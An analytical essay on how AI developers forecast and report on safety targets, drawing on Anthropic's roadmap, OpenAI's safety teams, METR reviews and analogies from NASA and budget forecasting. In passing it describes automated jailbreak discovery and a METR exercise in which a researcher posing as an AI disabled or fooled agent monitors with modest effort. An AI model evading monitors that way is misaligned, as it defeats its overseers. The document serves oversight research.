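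Anthropic met one of its hardest goals first. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders' best submissions on eight questions across three generations of classifier. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and it took one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had called this a research problem with unpredictable progress, and its "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal was, if anything, too cautious.

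The classifiers could still be vulnerable even if the goal is met, because the system only finds their weaknesses. The comparison covered only the biological classifiers, though the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. The best attackers may also find jailbreaks that the system misses, even though it outperformed the paid outsiders. Mowshowitz reads the August risk report as showing that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

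Anthropic did worse on the retired goal. It had moderate confidence in the parts that used interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) and high confidence in the rest of the alignment assessments. By its own account, interpretability became an important part of those assessments. But its red-teaming of the arguments that its models are aligned was less extensive than it had intended. On a plain reading, that work belonged to the high-confidence part.

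### When does a change weaken a goal?

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" revising its goals "in a less ambitious direction because we simply can't execute". It accepts other reasons for weakening a goal, including a better understanding of the risks.

The problem with the rule is that it depends on motive. When Anthropic postponed the secure research environment, it said it was moving people to other security improvements that it thought would do more good. That may well have been the right decision, but a team that is running late can nearly always find something more valuable to do, and an outsider can't tell whether the team chose to stop or had to. In July the company also changed its 90-day deadline for updating the published constitution. The deadline used to run from an internal update, and now it runs from the deployment of a model trained on that update. Anthropic called this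 a clarification, though it lets the company publish later.

A rule based on the direction of the change would be easier to check. The company could log every postponement, narrowing or retirement as a weakening, whatever the reason, and print the original date beside the new one. Readers could then count the weakenings. Two of the seven goals that Anthropic had completed or retired by October would qualify, or three counting the July change separately.

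The roadmap also mixes hopes with forecasts. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. It adds, "We hope and expect to meet these targets on time or ahead of schedule". The version that Anthropic (2026) published in May keeps this passage unchanged and still lists measures for upholding the constitution, although the company has retired that goal.

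This matters because the capability forecast has since changed. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, the August risk report lists safety measures that Anthropic planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold for automated research, including monitoring of all critical internal development. In October, that monitoring was still due on 1 January 2027. On 10 November, the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic may still complete the measures before those models exist, but it has dropped its commitment to pause, so it no longer has to wait if they are unfinished.

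### Research aims that run for years

OpenAI set a much larger goal in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team whose goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It defined success as having evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers. It said it was optimistic but gave no probability of success.

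OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. A forecaster in 2023 needed to estimate whether OpenAI would still have the team in 2027 and still be giving it the promised resources, as well as whether the science could work. Losing the team or its resources was the most likely way for the plan to fail.

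Anthropic published something closer to a forecast alongside its target for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that the company's goal was to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would bet strongly on the field reaching a similar stage within five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035, three to eight years after the target. A safety planner who read the whole essay would have used the later dates.

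In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from seeking a full explanation of neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already ran monitors based on tools for doing this, though the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

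It would be unfair to count this as a missed target, because Amodei's goal was to detect problems, and the new approach may do that sooner than the old one. The goal looks out of reach if "by 2027" meant the start of the year, but if it meant the end, the team has about a year to get from useful monitors to reliable ones.

### A procedure for these forecasts

A safety team can use the same four steps for a safeguard and for a research project:

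1. Split the claim into the steps that all have to succeed, and estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.
2. Find a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and start from how often those succeeded. Move away from that rate only for reasons that the team can write down.
3. Before red-teaming, write down the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguard in place) and what the red team will probably find.
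4. Compare the result with what the team wrote, and revise the residual risk.

Forecasters can split a claim about a safeguard into the steps it depends on and estimate each one. Suppose a team claims that its classifier will protect a model for six months. The classifier has to run on every route to the model, recognise dangerous requests, withstand new jailbreaks, raise alerts that somebody acts on, and keep working through software updates. If the team is 90% sure of each step and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Without doing this calculation, the team could easily report 90% for the whole claim.

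The steps may not be independent. The chance of complete success could be as high as 90% if one careless manager is behind every likely failure, because the failures would tend to happen together, but it is only 50% if no two failures coincide. The team should therefore consider what could break several steps at once, as the internal-traffic flag at Anthropic did when it switched off both the blocking and the logging.

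Splitting a forecast into steps can mislead in the other direction when the claim is about a disaster, because a long enough chain of steps makes anything look unlikely. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons on these grounds. The company put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance of its use within a decade at 5% to 20%. With ten such groups, these estimates give a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range Mowshowitz reports. The upper figure is 400 times the lower. Mowshowitz also thinks several of the inputs are far too low, and multiplying them compounds the error.

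Reference-class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar past projects, so planners don't have to guess what will go wrong this time. It works best with a lot of cases. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, written by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI (2004) for the British government, used the cost overruns of past projects. It advised railway planners to add 40% to their cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

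Anthropic's roadmap provides few cases, because the first target dates of only six goals had passed by 19 October. Anthropic met four of the six (67%) with a week's grace, which allows for the log not always giving the exact day of completion. It missed the secure research environment and constitution goals. Without the grace period, only two of the six can be confirmed from the log as met.

The jailbreak goal should not be counted yet, even though Anthropic completed it early, because two other goals with the same target date were still open in October. Counting it before the others would make the rate look too high, so all three should be added in January.

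Six cases can't support a precise figure. A common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 5 out of 8, or about 63%. If every success rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the true one lies between 34% and 87%. The six cases also involve different kinds of goals. Three of the four successes were writing a report, choosing projects and publishing proposals, which are mostly within a company's control. So for a hard research goal, a team at Anthropic would do better to start from perhaps 50% and look through the company's internal records for more cases. If the team wants to forecast 90%, it should be able to explain how its project differs from the ones that slipped.

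Estimates can also be too high when everyone is honest and nobody has a preference, because the option that tests best is often one whose result was inflated by test error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. Suppose a company tests five safeguards that would each stop 80% of attacks, with test errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and picks the one with the highest result. On average, the highest of five such results is 1.16 standard deviations too high, so the chosen safeguard will appear to stop about 92% of attacks but will stop only 80% in use.

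The effect grows with the number of candidates, from about 6 points with two to about 15 with ten. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh attacks and use only the new result. If there is no time, the company should move the estimate towards the average of all the candidates, by an amount that depends on how much the safeguards really differ. If true quality and test errors both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate should move halfway, so a winner at 92% among candidates averaging 80% should count as 86%. Managers who fund the research proposals with the most promising forecasts face the same problem, because they will tend to pick proposals whose forecasts were too optimistic.

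Suppose the builders of a classifier estimate its residual risk before red-teaming starts. They also write down that they expect the red team to find two working jailbreaks in 200 hours, with a 10% chance of five or more. The red team finds seven. Even after the builders fix all seven, their estimate of the residual risk should stay above the original until another round finds far fewer, because the classifier was easier to beat than they expected. Without a written forecast, most of them would probably remember having expected about seven.

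Two red teams working separately can also estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds eight and the other finds six, including four that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so its six are probably about half of all there are to find, which makes 12. Together the teams have found ten different jailbreaks, so about two are left. This is likely to be an underestimate, because both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones. The estimate also doesn't cover traffic that never reaches the classifier, which someone still has to check separately.

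## Giving the forecast to people who do not own the target

Even if a team splits its forecast into steps, starts from a reference class and writes everything down before testing, it will still want its own safeguard to work. The company could instead assign the forecast to people whose pay, promotion and reputation don't depend on the result. How much this helps depends on why the original forecast was wrong.

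### Bias, misstatement and silence

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, and its crew of seven died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

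By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if management's was.

NASA had a reference class available in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures among them, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials treated a requirement as a forecast when they objected that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

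Feynman thought NASA's managers may have given their number to reassure the government so that funding would continue, or may have sincerely believed it because they were so out of touch with their engineers. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F. NASA staff objected, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of the engineers' advice.

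A forecast that reaches the board can therefore be wrong for at least three reasons. In the running example of the classifier, whose true chance of being ready by 1 June is 35%, they look like this:

| What the engineer believes | What she reports | Problem | What an independent forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Sincere bias | Read the same test results without hoping for a particular answer |
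| 35% | 80% | Strategic misstatement | Little, unless she can get evidence that doesn't come through the engineer |
| 35% | Nothing | Silence | Ask her directly, and protect her if the answer is unwelcome |

When project leaders exaggerate their progress, their reports become less useful for predicting which projects will finish on time. Suppose half of a company's safeguards finish on time, and the leaders of those projects report that they are "on track" 95% of the time. If leaders are honest, only 20% of those whose projects will finish late also report "on track". A forecaster who hears "on track" should then put the chance of finishing on time at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. But if leaders lose staff for reporting bad news, and 70% of those with late projects say "on track", the chance is only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. A forecaster who knows how much leaders exaggerate can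 still get the average right, but she needs the raw test results to tell reliably which projects will finish late.

The best-known evidence of misstatement comes from public works. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates and would shrink with experience, so the best explanation was that promoters lied to get their projects approved.

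This pattern is consistent with lying but doesn't prove it. Governments tend to approve the projects with the lowest estimates, which leads to overruns even if every estimator is honest, for the same reason that the best-scoring safeguard usually performs worse than its score. Overruns also occur when planners add features after approval. An AI developer can rarely tell from forecast errors alone whether its managers are overoptimistic or dishonest, so it should choose arrangements that work in both cases.

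Some remedies work against sincere optimism or deliberate misreporting, but not both. Calibration training does not help a manager who already knows the true number but reports a different one. Conversable Economist (2021) discusses a proposal to give the forecasters of large projects "skin in the game" by rewarding accurate estimates. In the experiments on wishful thinking, payments for accuracy did little for people who were sincerely hopeful. They should do more when someone is choosing which number to report, provided that the reward exceeds what she gains from approval of her project.

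### Whom the team reports to, and who pays it

If an independent team reports to the head of product, that executive can soften or delay its forecast before it reaches the board. Reporting directly to the board, or to one of its committees, avoids this. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. Her boss, the finance chief, was behind the fraud and asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the board's audit committee, and the fraud became public within weeks.

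One drawback of having the forecasting team report to the board is that board members meet a few times a year and mostly can't judge whether a jailbreak result is alarming. The team may also hear about problems later than one that works closely with the researchers. A reasonable compromise is for the team to work alongside researchers every day while the board appoints its head, sets her pay and must approve her dismissal.

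Forecasters' pay is harder to arrange at an AI developer than at a government agency, because staff usually own shares. A forecaster whose savings are in the company's stock has a stake in every launch, whoever her boss is. The company could instead pay her in cash or in a fund that holds many companies. This would make hiring harder, since good candidates could become rich by taking an ordinary research job at the same company. If it makes hiring too hard, the company should at least pay forecasters no bonus tied to launches or revenue, and tell the board what shares they own.

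The budget should run for several years, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome forecast. It also has to cover computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get despite a public promise. Forecasters who can't run another test will have to rely on what the project team tells them. But a protected budget also protects a bad team, so the board should review the team's scores when the budget comes up for renewal.

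If forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy choose their own questions, they can raise their scores by forecasting things that are nearly certain. Someone else should choose the questions, starting with the ones that decisions depend on.

### What the team may see, and who may edit it

People who build a safeguard know things that no document contains, such as which test result was a fluke. An outside forecaster won't learn these things unless she has a right to ask. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the government's budget, has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs. An AI developer could give its forecasters the same right to see test results, incident logs and unreleased models, and to interview junior staff.

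METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which this kind of access was useful. A METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic and, acting in place of an AI model, needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find it much harder to do the same. A reviewer who had read only a description of the monitors would probably have missed both points.

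Giving forecasters wide access increases the risk of leaks. It also makes capture more likely, where people who are supposed to check a group come to share its interests. Forecasters who sit with a team for a year will come to like its members and hear its reasons for optimism every day. The company can rotate forecasters between projects every year or so, but each move loses some of what they have learned. Forecasters should also make their first forecast before they hear the target date.

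A complete ban on editing isn't practical, because somebody has to check a forecast for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker. The company can limit editors to removing such material and correcting facts, mark every removal, and keep the first version where the board can read it. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers, so outsiders can see when it could have come under pressure. Strict limits on editing may lead managers to share less with a team they can't control.

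Informal pressure is harder to limit. In Fortune (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Kokotajlo was right, a rule against editing finished documents would not have prevented the problem, because people were deciding not to write them.

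Forecasters therefore need ways to learn about doubts that people keep to themselves. They can collect anonymous probability estimates from everyone on a project, or use an internal prediction market. They can also ask each person "What would you expect to go wrong?", which is easier to answer than "Is your manager mistaken?" Anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, and in a team of four, people may soon work out who gave which answer.

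### Whether decision-makers have to answer

Managers can comply with every rule above and still ignore the forecast. Requiring them to respond to it in writing makes this visible. In 2009 the US Congress passed a weapons-buying law that required officials to disclose how confident they were in a programme's cost estimate. As first written, the law also made them justify any confidence level below 80%. They could still choose a low estimate that the programme was unlikely to meet, as long as they disclosed this.

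An AI developer's written answer could be two sentences long: "The forecast gives a 41% chance of meeting the June target. We are keeping June as the research team's target, but sales will not promise anything before January." If the written answers become a formality, the board can ask for them only when a plan assumes something the forecasters consider less than 50% likely.

Forecasters should not have the power to block a release, because a veto would give them a stake in the outcome. People would blame a forecaster for an accident she allowed but rarely for a delay she caused, so she would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. If the company wants somebody to have a veto, it should give it to a different person, who reads the forecast and is accountable for the decision.

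In September 2022 Britain's finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although the OBR had offered to prepare one. The pound and government bonds fell sharply, and the government abandoned most of the cuts within weeks. Under a law passed in 2024, the OBR has to produce its own assessment if a government announces measures of that size without asking for one. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for large launches, but its board would have to notice if the forecast was skipped, because there would be no bond market reaction.

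### What happened when governments separated the roles

Government budgets provide the best data on this question because many countries forecast the same quantities every year and the results are public. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examined official forecasts in 33 countries. Governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was worse during booms and in euro countries, which were subject to a rule capping deficits at 3% of GDP.

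Chile was the exception. Frankel found that its official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. The Chilean government sets a target for the budget balance after adjusting for the state of the economy. Since the early 2000s, independent expert panels have estimated the two numbers used in the adjustment, trend output and the long-run price of copper. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one country, and the copper price rose so much in those years that many forecasts, honest or not, would have turned out too low.

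A later paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016), comes closer to isolating the effect of having a stake in the outcome. Between 1999 and 2007, euro governments avoided forecasting deficits above the 3% limit, and were often wrong. Private forecasters covering the same countries and years did not share this reluctance. Bad luck can't explain the difference, because a surprise recession would have thrown off both groups' forecasts. Differences in method could explain some of it, but it is hard to see why they would matter so much at exactly 3%. This supports the claim that standing to suffer from crossing a threshold causes people to forecast that they won't cross it. An AI developer deciding whether its model has reached a capability threshold is in a very similar position.

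Creating an independent body may not fix the problem. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with fiscal councils, which are independent bodies that make or check budget forecasts, had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. But governments that already want honest forecasts are more likely to create a council, so some of the difference may come from the governments rather than the councils. Earlier work by Debrun and Kinda at the International Monetary Fund found that having a council made little difference by itself. Better results were associated with particular features, including independence from politics, a role in forecasting and a strong presence in public debate. This is also only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if councils work by making bad forecasts embarrassing.

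The OBR's record shows that an independent forecaster can still make the same error for years. From its creation in 2010, it kept forecasting that British productivity growth would soon return to about 2% a year, roughly its rate before the financial crisis, but growth stayed far lower. In November 2017 the OBR cut its forecast by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, and in November 2025 it cut its medium-term figure again, from 1.3% to 1.0%. It is more likely that the OBR relied on past growth rates that were no longer relevant than that it was trying to help the government. Its optimism did suit every government of the period, since higher productivity means more tax revenue, but other forecasters without a budget to defend made the same mistake. An independent team at an AI developer could forecast too little progress if it expects the pace of 2024 to continue and progress speeds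 up.

### Weapons costs and an oil company

The US Department of Defense has had a central office for independent cost estimates since the early 1970s. Since 2009 the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose director reports to the Secretary of Defense, has done this work. Independent estimates have not stopped overruns. *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (Arena, Leonard and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2006) found that costs rose by an average of 46% from the estimate at the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation and the number of units bought.

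That figure is weak evidence of how accurate the estimators were, because officials could set a budget below the independent estimate and the military could change what it was buying. In a later RAND study of 35 programmes, decisions such as adding requirements or buying more units accounted for over two-thirds of cost growth, and errors in the estimates for much less. Testing whether independence helps would require comparing the independent estimate with the programme office's estimate for the same weapon, and then with the cost of that weapon as originally specified. An AI developer that wants to evaluate its forecasters should record both the independent forecast and the project team's forecast from the start.

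Equinor, the Norwegian oil company formerly called Statoil, separated its forecasts from its targets without giving the forecasting to different people. Bjarte Bogsnes, who led the change, describes it in *Implementing Beyond Budgeting* (2009). A traditional budget uses one figure as the target, the forecast and the request for money. A manager wants that figure low as a target and high as a request for money, so nobody learns what she expects. From 2005 the company replaced annual budgets with three separate processes. It set ambitious targets, often relative to competitors, asked for forecasts that were as likely to be too high as too low, and approved spending when a project needed it instead of once a year.

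This removes a reason for misstatement and requires no new staff, so a small AI developer could copy it in a week. The evidence that it works comes mostly from the company's own account, which has no comparison with a similar company that kept its budgets. It also can't do much about sincere bias, because the person who hopes to hit the target still writes the forecast.

### What AI developers have inside the company

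Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team whose job includes criticising the company's own safety arguments. In October 2025 the company published a trial report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, with reviews by this team and by METR. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both reviews endorsed the overall rating but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. The team that wrote the report did not accept every criticism and published with some disagreements unresolved because it thought reaching consensus would take too long.

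Publishing an internal dissent is unusual and makes the review harder to ignore. But the reviewers worked for the company whose models they were rating. The two reviews were also not fully separate, because METR received a draft of the internal review near the start of its own work. Their agreement would have been stronger evidence if each group had written down a rating before seeing the other's.

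Williams and Freund list several other checks in Anthropic's policy: an anonymous channel for reporting violations, a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its main procedures, and a rule that staff with ordinary clearance can read unredacted risk reports. The last may be the most useful for forecasts, since hundreds of people who know the models can notice a claim that doesn't match their experience. However, Williams and Freund wrote that the company would be "grading its own homework" when a report didn't require outside review, and version 3.0 of the policy required it only if the model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the company had also redacted the report significantly.

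The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review at any time. It had not asked for one of the August 2026 risk report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next report. An unused power can still have some effect, because the people writing a report know the trust might use it, but that effect fades if the trust never does.

At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of its framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision on a release. A board committee on safety and security can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects, and an AGI Safety Council that recommends safeguards against the risks of very capable AI. In April 2025 the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the first and co-founder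 Shane Legg led the second. Members this senior can influence decisions, but they also help run the company. All of these bodies make decisions or advise on them, and none of the three companies is publicly known to have a separate team that makes forecasts and tracks their accuracy.

*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) proposes that AI developers set up a team of internal auditors, as most large companies already have, to check whether risk management works and report directly to the board. The auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that management can capture the auditors, and that the auditors may not be able to recognise bad practice in such a new field. Even without much technical skill, an auditor could pick 20 forecasts at random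 and trace each from the first number an engineer gave to the number the board saw, noting who changed it and why.

Legal requirements largely leave companies to decide who makes the forecast. Laws in California and New York require developers to report on risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but a company can comply with a report that its own launch team wrote. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also keep significant discretion over what goes into the reports.

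### The terms of METR's reviews

METR has published more detail than any other outsider about how it works with developers. For the 2025 sabotage report, it received the unredacted text and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which its review would depend. One concerned how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A question from somebody who doesn't share the company's assumptions is often enough to reveal such a mistake, even when nobody is hiding anything.

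METR also tried to test for misstatement by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency. Interviews like this are one of the few checks that work on both misstatement and silence, and a company could make its answers more credible by offering ten employees for interview.

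An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. A count could also fall because a company persuaded its reviewers to drop issues, and readers can't tell which happened from the final version alone. For its 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR published two versions, one about the report as it stood in April and one that allowed for the corrections it expected, so readers can compare them to see what changed.

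The 2026 review took place under a mutual confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could check the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, and removed nothing. It also held a veto during the pilot but didn't use it. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked what had happened if the review had never appeared. But METR can't know how the veto affected the review, and a reviewer may soften a sentence without being asked. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

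METR has since obtained better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had no right to approve its publication. METR still warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The companies took part voluntarily, so one that disliked the result could decline next time, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

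Timing limits what such reviews can do. METR began its official review of the automated-research section on 6 March 2026 and published it in May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6, so the review could correct the record but couldn't inform the decision to release. METR now favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of a single model at release. Periodic assessments would suit a forecast well, because reviewers could deliver the forecast before anyone had chosen a launch date.

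### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

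In a reply reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. More outside testing could bring in people with less at stake. The other measures may make the models safer, but they don't change who sets the launch date or how much time people get to write a safety report.

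This is one person's account, and the press reported his complaint as one about speed and culture, which isn't evidence that anyone changed his findings. In the week that Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI would not have done that if its safety process were purely for show. Robinson's complaint could still be true if the tests can stop a launch when the result is clear, while a rushed schedule affects the cases that need another week of work.

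OpenAI's safety teams have also been short-lived. After the Superalignment team, it lost its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several more senior departures from safety and ethics roles that summer. Whatever the reasons for these departures, a team that lasts 16 months can't build a track record on forecasts that take two years to resolve, and nobody is left to explain the wrong ones. If a company reorganises its forecasters, it should give their open forecasts to a named successor.

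### Signs that independence is nominal

Someone who has to judge a company's arrangement should ask for the forecasts and correspondence from its last few big decisions as well as the organisation chart. Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation, but several together suggest that the team is independent in name only:

- The executive who owns the launch date also sets the head forecaster's pay or can dismiss her.
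- The forecasters earn bonuses tied to launches, or nobody has asked what shares they own.
- The team gets summaries from the project's managers and has to ask their permission to speak to an engineer or run a test.
- Its 50% dates keep landing on the target dates. With ambitious targets, an honest forecast should usually be later.
- It first hears the question after the company has announced the answer.
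- Managers comment on drafts, and nobody keeps the version from before the comments.
- Outside reviewers can't disclose that a review is taking place, so the company could block it without anyone noticing.
- The board sees a colour or a word such as "low", while the probability stays with management.
- Decision-makers have overruled the forecast several times and never written down why.
- Nobody can name a plan, budget or launch date that changed because of a forecast.
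- The company dissolves the team, or moves its head to another job, before its most important forecasts come due.

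## Registering questions and thresholds in advance

An independent forecast is of little use if the people who wanted a different answer can change the question after seeing the result. Pre-registration makes such changes visible. Before anyone knows the result, the company records the question, the measurement, the threshold and what it will do for each outcome, and keeps the record where nobody can alter it.

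Registering a forecast and its threshold in advance stops people from changing either one later, but it doesn't make the forecast less biased. Suppose an engineer sincerely registers an 80% chance that a classifier will be ready by 1 June, when 35% would be realistic, and "ready" is defined as stopping 99 of 100 test attacks. In June she can't claim to have expected trouble all along, and management can't decide that stopping 90 was enough. A hopeful team may also register a test that is too easy, though outsiders can at least criticise it before there is a result to defend.

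Choosing a measure after seeing the results can badly distort the conclusion. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and the company has five reasonable tests, each of which would wrongly clear it 20% of the time. If the company names one test in advance, the chance of a wrong clearance is 20%. If it runs all five and relies on the most reassuring result, the chance rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8^5), assuming the errors are independent. This can happen without any dishonesty if the team finds the reassuring test the most convincing.

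### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Public registries of planned medical trials have existed long enough to compare results from before and after they opened. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, collected 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and of the 25 trials published after that, 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

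Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If none of those 12 was among the two successes, researchers free to pick their main outcome afterwards could have presented 14 of the 25 trials (56%) as successes, which is almost exactly the success rate of the earlier trials.

Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new drugs less room to do better, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin could discount placebo use and industry funding as explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry funding was unrelated to the results. But only the later trials had registered in advance, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes over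 the same period.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports from roughly the same years. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers have any results. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with only 44% of the 71 registered reports.

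Registration can't explain all of this gap either. A registered report also removes the journal's preference for positive findings, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt. Of the 71 reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, and people often repeat a study because they distrust the original. But even among the 30 that tested something new, only half supported their hypothesis.

Researchers also switch outcomes after registering them. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared the registered and published main outcomes of 147 adequately registered trials and found that they differed in 46 (31%). They could judge the effect of the change in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

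Leading journals did little to stop this. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 new trials in five top medical journals for *COMPare* (2019) and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction letter. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and some editors disputed the project's judgments. A company that registers its tests therefore also needs to appoint someone to compare each report with the registration and authorize them to publish the differences.

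### Registered forecasts at AI developers

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

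OpenAI released the predictions and the results at the same time, so outsiders had to take its word that the predictions came first. OpenAI also had little temptation to cheat, because no launch depended on the score. It wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large training runs, but it is not known to have published any for its later models.

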